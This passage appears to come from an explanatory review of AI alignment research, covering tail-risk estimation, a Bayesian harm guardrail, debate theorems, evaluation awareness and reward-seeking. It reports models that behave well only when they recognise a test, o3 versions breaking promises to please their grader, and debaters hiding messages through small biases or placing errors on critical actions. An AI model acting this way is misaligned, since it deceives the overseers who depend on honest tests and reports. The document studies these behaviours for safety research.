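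They would also need a way to find the explanation. ARC plans to build it up during training, using no more compute than the training itself. One reason to do this during training is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account of the agenda, concludes that analysing a finished network could be hopeless in the worst case, but that someone who watches the training can record each structure as it forms.

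#### Results on random networks

ARC's main recent result is about untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In these simple networks, every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and correlations of the neurons in each layer from those in the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. Tracking more complicated correlations makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

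Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the algorithm beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common kind. In networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the algorithm was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling.

The algorithm also did well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,695. In networks with eight hidden layers, however, the most elaborate version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also trained a tiny network with the algorithm. This was slightly less efficient than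 ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees apply only to random weights.

Earlier experiments on trained networks were less encouraging. Hilton and Gabe Wu tried to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a rare word. Their best method that used the model's internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for that bias. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer sampling method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Better sampling may be enough for many accidental failures, but it still has to reach the inputs that cause the failure, which is hard when the model recognises forged documents.

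#### What ARC is betting on

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup. The approach rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising patterns eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if training can produce a network, a similar search can find an explanation for it. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

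ARC's approach depends mainly on the second bet, but ARC has little evidence for that bet so far. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and giving it to an estimator, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

A former ARC researcher raises another difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some facts that a language model learns, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation inside the model, so an explanation of the model has to assume them. But if the explanation is also allowed to assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it could miss the deception it is meant to reveal.

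Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the explanation should assume only simple facts about the data and derive the network's behaviour from them. The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts wouldn't find it. The answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC hasn't tested it yet and is first trying to explain networks that perform purely computational tasks.

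Even complete success would leave gaps. The estimate covers only catastrophes that some detector can recognise, and Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a suitable detector. The reply in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* says that ARC's agenda doesn't promise that all future systems will be aligned, so it offers no guarantee in the successor limit.

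### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it, but wouldn't pursue goals or act to change the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to calculate the probability of an answer. The system would keep track of its uncertainty instead of settling on a single theory. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks a separate AI agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

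A guardrail can't simply trust the most likely theory, because that theory might be wrong about the one action that matters. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for an upper bound on the true risk in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. Suppose there is a list of theories, one of which, τ*, is true. Each theory τ has a prior probability P(τ), assigned before any data arrive, and a posterior probability P(τ | data), which Bayes' rule updates as they come in. Let h(τ, x) be the probability of harm from action x if τ is true. Slightly simplified, their bound for data of any kind is:

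**Harm bound.** With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action x, h(τ*, x) is at most the largest h(τ, x) among theories τ with P(τ | data) ≥ δ × P(τ*).

The proof shows that evidence is unlikely to greatly lower the probability of the true theory, τ*. If the data come from τ*, the expected value of 1/P(τ* | data) never rises, so the posterior probability of τ* has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it doesn't fall that low, the guardrail still considers τ*, and the most pessimistic theory it considers must predict at least as much harm as τ* does.

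For example, suppose the true theory had a prior of one in 1,000 and δ is 1%. The guardrail has to consider every theory with a posterior probability of at least one in 100,000. If an action has a 30% chance of causing a disaster under just one of these theories, the guardrail uses 30% as the risk, even if the action is harmless under every other theory.

δ is the chance that the data are misleading. If they aren't, the bound holds for every action at once, including one that an adversary picked. A scheming model therefore can't choose where to place a few errors, as it can under the error tolerance in debate. The paper also has a version for independent observations from a fixed source. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the truth, and a single cautious theory eventually gives a valid bound, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

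The key assumption is that the prior gives the true theory, τ*, enough probability. If τ* isn't on the list of theories, the bound fails. Designers also need a lower limit on P(τ*) to decide which theories to consider. If they set it too high, they may leave out the truth. If they set it very low, they admit so many far-fetched theories that almost any useful action will probably count as harmful under at least one of them. For example, if the prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, a 1,000-bit theory starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹, and almost no theory would fall below a limit low enough to include it.

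A real Scientist AI would also have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, because nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for realistic theories. The bound applies to the exact posterior, so it could fail wherever the network's approximation is poor. The 2025 proposal is a research plan and doesn't prove that such a network would be accurate enough. Somebody also has to define harm, as with ARC's detector.

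### Learning theory and irreversible mistakes

Learning theorists usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start:

Regret(T) = expected reward of the best policy over T steps − expected reward of the agent over T steps

A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. If it grows like √T, the agent has lost about 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and about 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per step. The loss per step goes to zero, and the agent becomes nearly as good as one that knew the environment all along. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments.

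The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy wants to base alignment on results of this kind. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general theory of agents, in which an alignment guarantee would be a bound on regret as measured by the user's preferences. The proofs are about an idealised learning agent, and the usual theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. That assumption is hard to believe, because the real world is far more complicated than any agent in it.

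Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. For example, a hypothesis could be that a machine works at least 90% of the time, with no assumption about what determines the failures. The agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy derive upper and lower bounds on regret for agents of this kind. The bounds are tight enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. They don't show whether a computer could run the agent efficiently.

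That is a serious gap for anyone who wants a guarantee about prosaic AI. *Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists as one open problem finding a prior that favours simple hypotheses and still allows fast planning and fast calculation of regret. Candidates include two of Kosoy's constructions. With such a prior, alignment proofs could apply to agents that run on real hardware, rather than to idealisations such as Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and can't be run on any computer.

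#### Explorers that destroy themselves

AISI points out that online training keeps regret low on average but still permits single errors, which can be disastrous. Most regret theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that its environment sometimes resets. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) shows what can happen without such assumptions.

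An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy available from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is, with probability 1, eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated means roughly that the agent loses the ability to bring about a given event even if it tries. The proof assumes that, in the true environment, the agent can never get arbitrarily close to the maximum possible reward for the rest of time.

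A lever that the agent has never pulled shows why. Everything the agent has observed is consistent with a world in which pulling the lever brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never pulled it would fail in that world, so an agent with a guarantee for every world must eventually pull it. If the lever is connected to a bomb, the agent destroys itself, and this catastrophe can be the reason the guarantee in the limit holds, because no policy can do any better once the agent is destroyed.

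The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality in every computable environment is the wrong thing to ask for in a dangerous world. It doesn't imply that today's models will explore until they destroy themselves, since nobody has proved that they are optimal in this sense.

#### Learning from a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, such as a person, explore on its behalf. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Mentee is guaranteed only to eventually do at least about as well as the mentor, not to find the best possible policy. It can do better than the mentor, and did so in a simple simulated environment where the mentor was weak.

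Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter added caution to this idea in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them, much as Bengio's guardrail uses the most pessimistic plausible theory. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened, even if its designers never thought to forbid it. The agent asks the mentor for help less and less often, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The result assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one, and the idealised agent needs far too much computation to build.

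Later results relax some of these requirements. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for environments in which some mistakes are permanent. Both its regret and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of steps on which it needs the mentor approaches zero. The result assumes that what the algorithm learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

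Developers already use a rough version of the mentor idea when they take a language model trained to imitate human text and train it by reward, penalising it for straying too far from the original model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail with a sufficiently advanced agent. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't predict exactly what the person would do, so it assigns some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including bad ones. An agent that seeks reward can steer into such situations and misbehave there with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues suggest allowing only actions that the agent is confident the person might take, and having it ask for help otherwise. But a superhuman agent would often face situations that no person has dealt with, where its mentor might not know what is safe either.

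## Whether a theorem about the limit says anything about a trained network

An asymptotic guarantee assumes the best possible play, but developers deploy a network after a training run of limited length and may not know whether it has found that play. Even if it has, it will make the few errors the guarantee allows, and those could be the ones that matter most.

### What gradient descent finds

The debate theorems describe an equilibrium of the whole game. Gradient descent makes only small changes, so it can stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps but a large one would. UK AISI points out that learning theory guarantees a near-optimal result only for convex problems, in which the loss forms a single bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem.

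A flattening reward curve suggests that training has converged, but it may have converged on the wrong solution. Buhl and colleagues warn that gradient descent might get stuck, or take too long because a network's learned intuitions expand into enormous trees of step-by-step argument. They think exploration hacking is the main danger, but call this "mostly a hunch".

Exploration hacking may not show up in the reward curve. If a debater knows a winning counterargument but almost never uses it, the reward levels off just as it would if the debater had nothing left to learn.

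Developers can look for this failure by testing whether the model could be earning much more reward. One proposal is to take many answers from a weaker, trusted model and keep the best. If the best answer beats the trained debater's, the debater is missing a strategy it should have found. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall, it probably wasn't leaving good strategies unexplored. But the trusted model may be too weak to find the missing strategy, and the opponent might be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues expect a real guarantee to need new methods for looking inside the network.

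### What singular learning theory might add

UK AISI hopes singular learning theory could supply some of these methods. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It measures how much of the parameter space around a solution does almost as well as the solution itself. The volume of settings whose loss is within x of the best shrinks roughly like x^λ as x gets smaller. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a small λ means the solution is in a broad basin.

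With n training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B's, but a learning coefficient 50 lower. With 10,000 examples, B's better fit gives it an advantage of 100 and A's broader basin gives it an advantage of about 460, so the learner favours A. With 100,000 examples, the advantages are 1,000 for B and about 576 for A, so the learner favours B. More data alone can therefore move the learner to a different kind of solution.

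AISI suggests tracking the learning coefficient during training as a possible sign of such changes. Researchers could also measure a network's susceptibilities, or how strongly its parts respond to a small change in the training data. Buhl and colleagues would use these measurements to look for extra data that would have an unusually large effect on reward, which could reveal a strategy the model had been avoiding.

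This is still some way from a proof of convergence. The formula describes a Bayesian learner, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the data also change as the model's behaviour does. And a network that settles in a broad basin isn't necessarily honest. Developers might be able to use the theory to detect that a network has changed in kind, but they would still have to find out what the change was.

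### A limit without a speed

Suppose the error rate of one training method falls as 1/√R, where R is the amount of resources, and another's falls as 1/log₁₀ R. Both go to zero in the limit. To reach an error rate of one in 100,000, the first method needs an R of ten billion, and the second needs an R with 100,001 digits. A theorem that establishes only the limit doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

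The 2018 debate theorem set no limit on the time a debater could take to find a flaw, which has already caused trouble for debate. Later theorems therefore account for the amount of work required. In the 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, the honest debater's work grows only in proportion to the number of levels, d, while the number of repeated debates grows like ρᵈ, where ρ is the fragility limit. With ρ = 4, the 300 or so debates that are enough at three levels become nearly five million at ten. Developers can decide whether running that many debates is practical. However, the figures are for debates between systems that have already been trained, so they don't show how long it would take to train good debaters.

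Buhl and colleagues also give a rate for learning during deployment. With a perfect training objective, they say, it would be possible to keep the total shortfall from an aligned system to the order of

b × k × √T

Here b is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, and T is the number of decisions. If b is 1, k is 100 decisions and the hidden constant is 1, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. This bound is much more useful than a limit alone, though the average can still be good when one decision is very bad.

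A limit theorem that gives no convergence rate can still help researchers reject methods. If the best strategy in a training game is dishonest even when all players have unlimited resources, more computing power won't fix the problem. But an honest optimum in the limit isn't enough to certify that any particular network is honest.

### Where the remaining errors fall

Suppose a theorem guarantees an error rate of at most one in 100,000. A system that takes ten million actions may then fail up to 100 times. Suppose 50 of those actions are critical, such as reports on whether a successor is safe to deploy. If the failures fall at random, the expected number of critical failures is 50/100,000, or one in every 2,000 such deployments. If the system chooses where to fail, it can fail on all 50 critical actions and still satisfy the guarantee. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the expected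 number of critical failures is 100,000 times higher in the second.

The permitted errors can cluster in bad places without being deliberate. If reviewers have a blind spot about one kind of safety test, the selection effect that Bowkis and colleagues describe could concentrate the errors there.

Developers could demand a smaller ε, but even to expect fewer than one failure in ten million actions, they would need an ε below one in ten million.

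An easier remedy is to change the distribution that the guarantee covers. If half of its cases are critical, an overall error rate of one in 100,000 allows at most one error in 50,000 critical cases, even if every error falls there. Fifty critical actions drawn from the same distribution would then have at most 0.001 expected failures. This works only if developers can recognise critical actions in advance and reproduce them convincingly in training. If the system can distinguish real critical actions from the training cases, it can act correctly in training and still fail on the real ones.

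UK AISI also suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome. Three independent copies that each err once in 100,000 cases would produce a wrong majority about three times in ten billion. But if a model's errors are deliberate, its copies could all make the same ones. The system could also abstain when it isn't confident, which AISI lists as an open problem, but developers may then learn least about the cases it declines.

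### Judges who are wrong in the same way

All of these guarantees depend on the judge. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols appeared to succeed, and found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models become more capable, so the earlier results may overstate how well people will judge stronger systems.

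Irving proposed a partial remedy in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. The change to debate works like this:

1. The critic chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones on which people can't be trusted.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
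3. If the debate reaches a marked question, the critic may replace the human answer with any answer it likes.

With unlimited debaters, the prover wins exactly when it has an argument that survives every such set of replacements. A complete list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so Irving would save a snapshot of the critic at the start and ask a fresh copy of it about each question. The snapshot would have to anticipate much of the debate, and he isn't sure how efficient debaters could do that.

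Choosing μ is also difficult. Suppose people are wrong about 1,000 of a million ordinary questions. Debaters trained to win might steer nearly every debate towards those 1,000. People would then be right 99.9% of the time on ordinary questions and almost never in debates. Developers can observe which questions the trained debaters produce and use that distribution as μ, but it is much harder to be confident that people answer such strange questions well.

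In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose or verify ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. Another was that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second method would give the most protection that still allows useful work, but that may not be enough.

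The discussion also raised a problem with debates on narrow subjects. The questions relevant to whether one particular program ever halts are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so the critic could mark every one of them, and the prover would lose even if it was right. The same could happen in a debate about the code of a single AI system, unless μ gives that subject enough weight.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how much easier checking becomes when a conclusion doesn't depend on a few judgements. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when any fraction ε of the human answers change. A single prover can then present the whole computation, and the judge can spot-check it. Suppose ε is 1%. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, 460 random checks will find a false one about 99% of the time. If 1% or fewer are false, the output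 is still correct. The full protocol also has to establish that the prover asked the right questions. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first commits to its record with checksums, short summaries that make the record hard to change.

This removes the need for two equally capable debaters, but only for computations that tolerate errors. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method of this kind works for every computation that relies on human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help with careless mistakes and individual quirks, but not with a bias that most people share and that survives rephrasing.

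### Debaters who have to learn the judge

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on debate has concentrated on the wrong kind of superhuman ability. The 2018 work on debate modelled an AI that could solve any problem in PSPACE. Under a widely held thesis in computer science, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computer, so even a superintelligence probably couldn't solve the worst cases of such problems. If AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. The paper concludes that a theory of oversight should explain how a model learns the right answers as well as how to check them.

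In their model, the debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides. They know only a set V of possible judges, one of which is real. In each round:

1. The debaters receive a question, and the Proposer predicts "yes" or "no".
2. The Proposer and the Responder take turns to give a fixed number of arguments.
3. The judge gives a verdict, which the debaters see. They never see the correct answer.

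The correct answer is the one a Proposer with the right arguments could defend against anything the Responder said. The debaters succeed if they make fewer than some fixed number of wrong predictions in total, however long they play.

The **debate learning dimension**, DLdim(V), is the maximum over all debate trees of the minimum over paths q of the maximum over answer sets h of m(h, q).

A debate tree specifies the next verdict and question for every move the debaters could make, and a path q is one complete run through it. An answer set h gives the correct answers under a judge in V that is consistent with every verdict in q, and m(h, q) is the number of predictions in q that are wrong according to h. The dimension is therefore the number of mistakes that the worst questions and verdicts can force on the best debaters. Lechner and colleagues prove that cooperating debaters who don't randomise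 can learn with a limited number of mistakes exactly when this dimension is finite. The lowest limit they can achieve equals the dimension.

#### Winning is not the same as learning

The usual objective in debate is to win as often as possible. A small example shows why this can be a poor objective during learning. There is one question, and the Proposer can make either a good argument or a bad one. The judge gives the correct verdict after the good argument, whatever the Responder says, but repeats the Responder's answer after the bad one.

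Suppose the Responder always agrees with the Proposer. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. It then wins every round and never has a reason to change, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the rounds. If the Responder always disagrees, the Proposer keeps losing until it finds the right answer and the good argument, after 1.5 losses on average.

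A perfect Proposer beats both strategies every time, so a Responder that minimizes only its worst-case number of losses has no reason to prefer the second. Lechner and colleagues instead measure the Responder's regret, which is its losses beyond the unavoidable ones. They prove that the total number of mistakes is at most the two debaters' combined regret.

Low worst-case regret still isn't always enough. In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while adversarial debaters with the best possible worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds. The proof shows only that adversarial debaters can achieve this regret without learning, although the paper's introduction describes the example as a case in which they can't learn. The proof picks a Proposer that keeps guessing at random on a question whose answer the judge has already revealed. A Proposer that remembered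 the answer would have the same worst-case regret and would learn.

#### A few wrong verdicts

Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than corrupted answers do in ordinary online learning. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answers apart from a few corrupted ones, and its error rate can approach the share of corrupted answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that in debate, for every dimension D, there is a set of judges for which k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of k × D mistakes.

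With D = 20 and k = 1,000, their proof gives about 20,000 expected mistakes in 80,000 rounds, so wrong verdicts in at most 1.25% of the rounds lead to wrong predictions in about 25% of them. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16 × k × D mistakes in expectation, so the damage can't grow much faster than this.

These results give good reason not to assume that a small rate of human error leads to a small rate of model error. But they are worst-case results too, with unfavourable questions and carefully placed errors. They also assume an ideal learner that can track every judge consistent with its experience, however much computation that takes. Lechner and colleagues replace worst-case analysis of computation with worst-case analysis of learning. To explain a system like AlphaFold, the theory would also have to use the regularities in real data that they say give such systems their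 advantage.

### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A debater can also pursue a second aim without giving a wrong answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover can win honestly while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked the judge to decide the cause.

The formal construction uses debate with cross-examination. The prover's stated probabilities can't be perfectly accurate, so the cross-examiner has to tolerate small differences. A prover that wants to reveal whether a hidden fact is true can add a small amount Δ to every honest estimate if it is true and subtract Δ if it is false.

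If Δ is less than an eighth of the difference at which the cross-examiner objects, the prover's chance of winning hardly changes. The information about the hidden fact still accumulates over the T rounds. The paper proves that the amount revealed is at least on the order of

h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h is the initial uncertainty about the fact, in bits. A slightly biased coin works the same way: no single toss reveals the bias, but enough tosses do. For the least sensitive computations that the theorem covers, Δ can be almost 1/2,400. After about six million rounds, Δ²T reaches 1, and the judge's record contains a substantial part of the hidden information. The theorem assumes that the true probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, since nearly certain steps leave little room for such signals.

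To address this, the paper also lets the cross-examiner object to the average error over the last W rounds. In the same example, a window of 10,000 rounds catches a constant bias of 1/15,000 or more. An honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a prover with such a bias wins at most once in 150. If the window covered the whole computation, Δ²T would be below 1/22,500 for any constant bias too small for this guarantee. But longer windows require more work from the verifier, and a prover could alternate positive and negative biases in a prearranged pattern that cancels out in the average.

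UK AISI's more general idea is "unexploitable search", which would make a model choose among acceptable answers with the right kind of randomness. A model that can't control which valid answer it gives has less room to hide a message or prepare a later exploit. Defining the right kind of randomness is an open problem. The result about hidden messages is consistent with the theorems on correct verdicts, but it means that a safety case also has to account for what people and other AI systems might learn from the rest of the record.

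### What it costs to agree about everything

A guarantee could also be true but impractical to obtain. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models alignment as agreement between N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each agent starts with its own beliefs and exchanges messages with the others. They agree if, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value probably differ by at most a small amount g.

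Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/g) bits

This bound does not depend on how intelligent the agents are. For ten objectives, five agents and a gap of 1%, it is about 1,700 bits, ignoring an unspecified constant. For a million objectives, it is about 170 million bits, or 20 megabytes. That is a small file, but if people had to supply much of it as simple ratings, they would need to make millions of judgements. The number of bits becomes impossibly large only if the number of objectives is itself astronomical.

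A stronger bound applies when each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first work out a shared starting point in a particular way. It replaces log(1/g) with Sν + log(1/g), where S is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. With 100 yes-or-no facts, S is about 10³⁰, so such agents could never exchange enough messages unless their initial beliefs were extremely close.

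Nayebi also estimates how many steps agents with limited computing power need to reach agreement. In one example, where two agents have a shared starting point and a very loose standard of agreement, the estimate is a number with more than ten trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one procedure, which makes the agents closely imitate ideal reasoners, so it doesn't rule out a faster procedure.

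Nayebi's conclusion that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" also goes further than the proof, which shows that agents who learn about one another's beliefs only by sampling may need exponentially many samples to find a rare difference. The link to reward hacking is an interpretation of that result. The result wouldn't apply to a method that finds rare failures without sampling, such as the one ARC is trying to develop.

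The bounds count against any plan to have people and AI systems agree on every human value in every possible situation. They don't rule out agreement on a short list of objectives, or on tasks whose structure the agents can exploit. An AI might also be safe without agreeing with people about most things, if it reliably accepted correction. Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle" and recommends setting separate error tolerances for the situations that matter most to safety. This is the same remedy as giving critical actions more weight in the guarantee, and it depends on people identifying those situations before a capable system finds one they missed.

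## Whether measurements on today's models predict stronger ones

Suppose a company runs the same safety tests on three generations of a model, and the share of tests in which the model misbehaves falls from 8% to 4% to 2%. Training may be working, so that the true rate halves with each generation. Or the true rate may have stayed at 8%, while the three models recognised 0%, 50% and 75% of the tests as tests and behaved well in those. In that case,

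measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

which also comes to 8%, 4% and 2%. More tests of the same kind would only make these figures more precise. Yet in a million real tasks, the third model would misbehave about 20,000 times if training is working and about 80,000 times if the model is recognising tests. If the pattern continues, the fourth model will score 1% in either case, and its true rate will be either 1% or 8%.

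To choose between these explanations, the company has to find out how often its models recognise tests and how they behave when they do.

### How often models recognise a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, has some evidence on both. They compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run for capabilities only, with no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. Separate experiments on OpenAI's o3 showed that reasoning about being in a test makes the model less likely to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule.

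The same project trained o3 to apply written rules against covert behaviour. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while the share of samples in which it mentioned a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. For test recognition to explain the whole fall, o3 would have to recognise about 97% of the tests but rarely say so. Even the rise to 20.6% in the other run is too small to produce the example above, because if that model behaved well in every test it mentioned, a measured rate of 8% would fall only to about 6.5%.

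This suggests that much of the improvement is real, unless models often recognise tests without saying so. Apollo also found that models often guess a test's purpose wrongly, and sometimes misbehave after guessing it correctly. The improvement was fairly durable too: safety training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%, and further capability training raised it only to 0.8%. But Apollo thinks awareness of being tested may explain part of the reduction, and considers the method insufficient for future models.

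If models' ability to recognize tests grew predictably with their size, developers could correct test scores for it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The study left out the Qwen family because that family's results looked anomalous. Two 2026 studies that included Qwen found a much less regular pattern. Both used AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

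*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best probe's score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, and partly recovered in larger models. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

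*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detection scores rose only weakly with model size, by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, the best detector in the study, which scored 0.714, would need about 30 times as many parameters to match a human baseline of 0.819. Training a model to follow instructions made a bigger difference, adding 0.05 to 0.17 with no change in size. The jump in OpenAI's experimental run also came from training. A company that corrected its scores for model size could therefore be badly wrong after changing its training methods.

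### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A model can also score well for the wrong reason without recognising that it is being tested. It may have learned to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

Ordinary scores can't distinguish reward-seeking from alignment, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, written like news articles or textbooks, in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and were given a task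 they could finish only by using it.

Højmark and colleagues tried this on early and late versions of o3 from a run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

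The late version would look more honest than the early one on a test where the grader seemed to want honesty, but it would break far more promises when the grader seemed to want finished work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain why they needed two opposite sets of documents. A model that reads many documents about a grader's preference for some coding style may adopt that style just because it has seen the style so often, or because it infers that users want it too. Training two copies of the model on opposite sets, each including an authority that disagrees with the grader, should largely cancel out those influences. To check the method, they trained models to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. In a short Python test, the method identified the right authority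 each time. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward followed the grader's supposed coding preference by a margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The results show that a model can become more responsive to its grader during training while its score on an ordinary test stays the same or improves. Grader-following grew more on some coding tests than on others. The results don't show that the released o3 is this sensitive to its grader, because released models also go through safety training.

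Several results suggest that newer models really do behave better. Apollo Research says visible forms of misbehaviour are dropping in frontier models, and Leike saw the same in Anthropic's audits. If the third model in the opening example scored well because it recognised tests, reducing its recognition rate from 75% to 50% should double its measured misbehaviour, from 2% to 4%. When Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.5 less likely to recognise tests, its misbehaviour fell instead. This result is weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because a model that doesn't recognise a test may still have learned what usually scores well.

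### A failure that followed a formula

Some alignment failures do follow a regular curve, and the best-known example is reward over-optimisation. Developers optimise answers for a high score from a reward model, a network that predicts people's preferences. The answers get better at first, but with enough optimisation they get worse while their score keeps rising.

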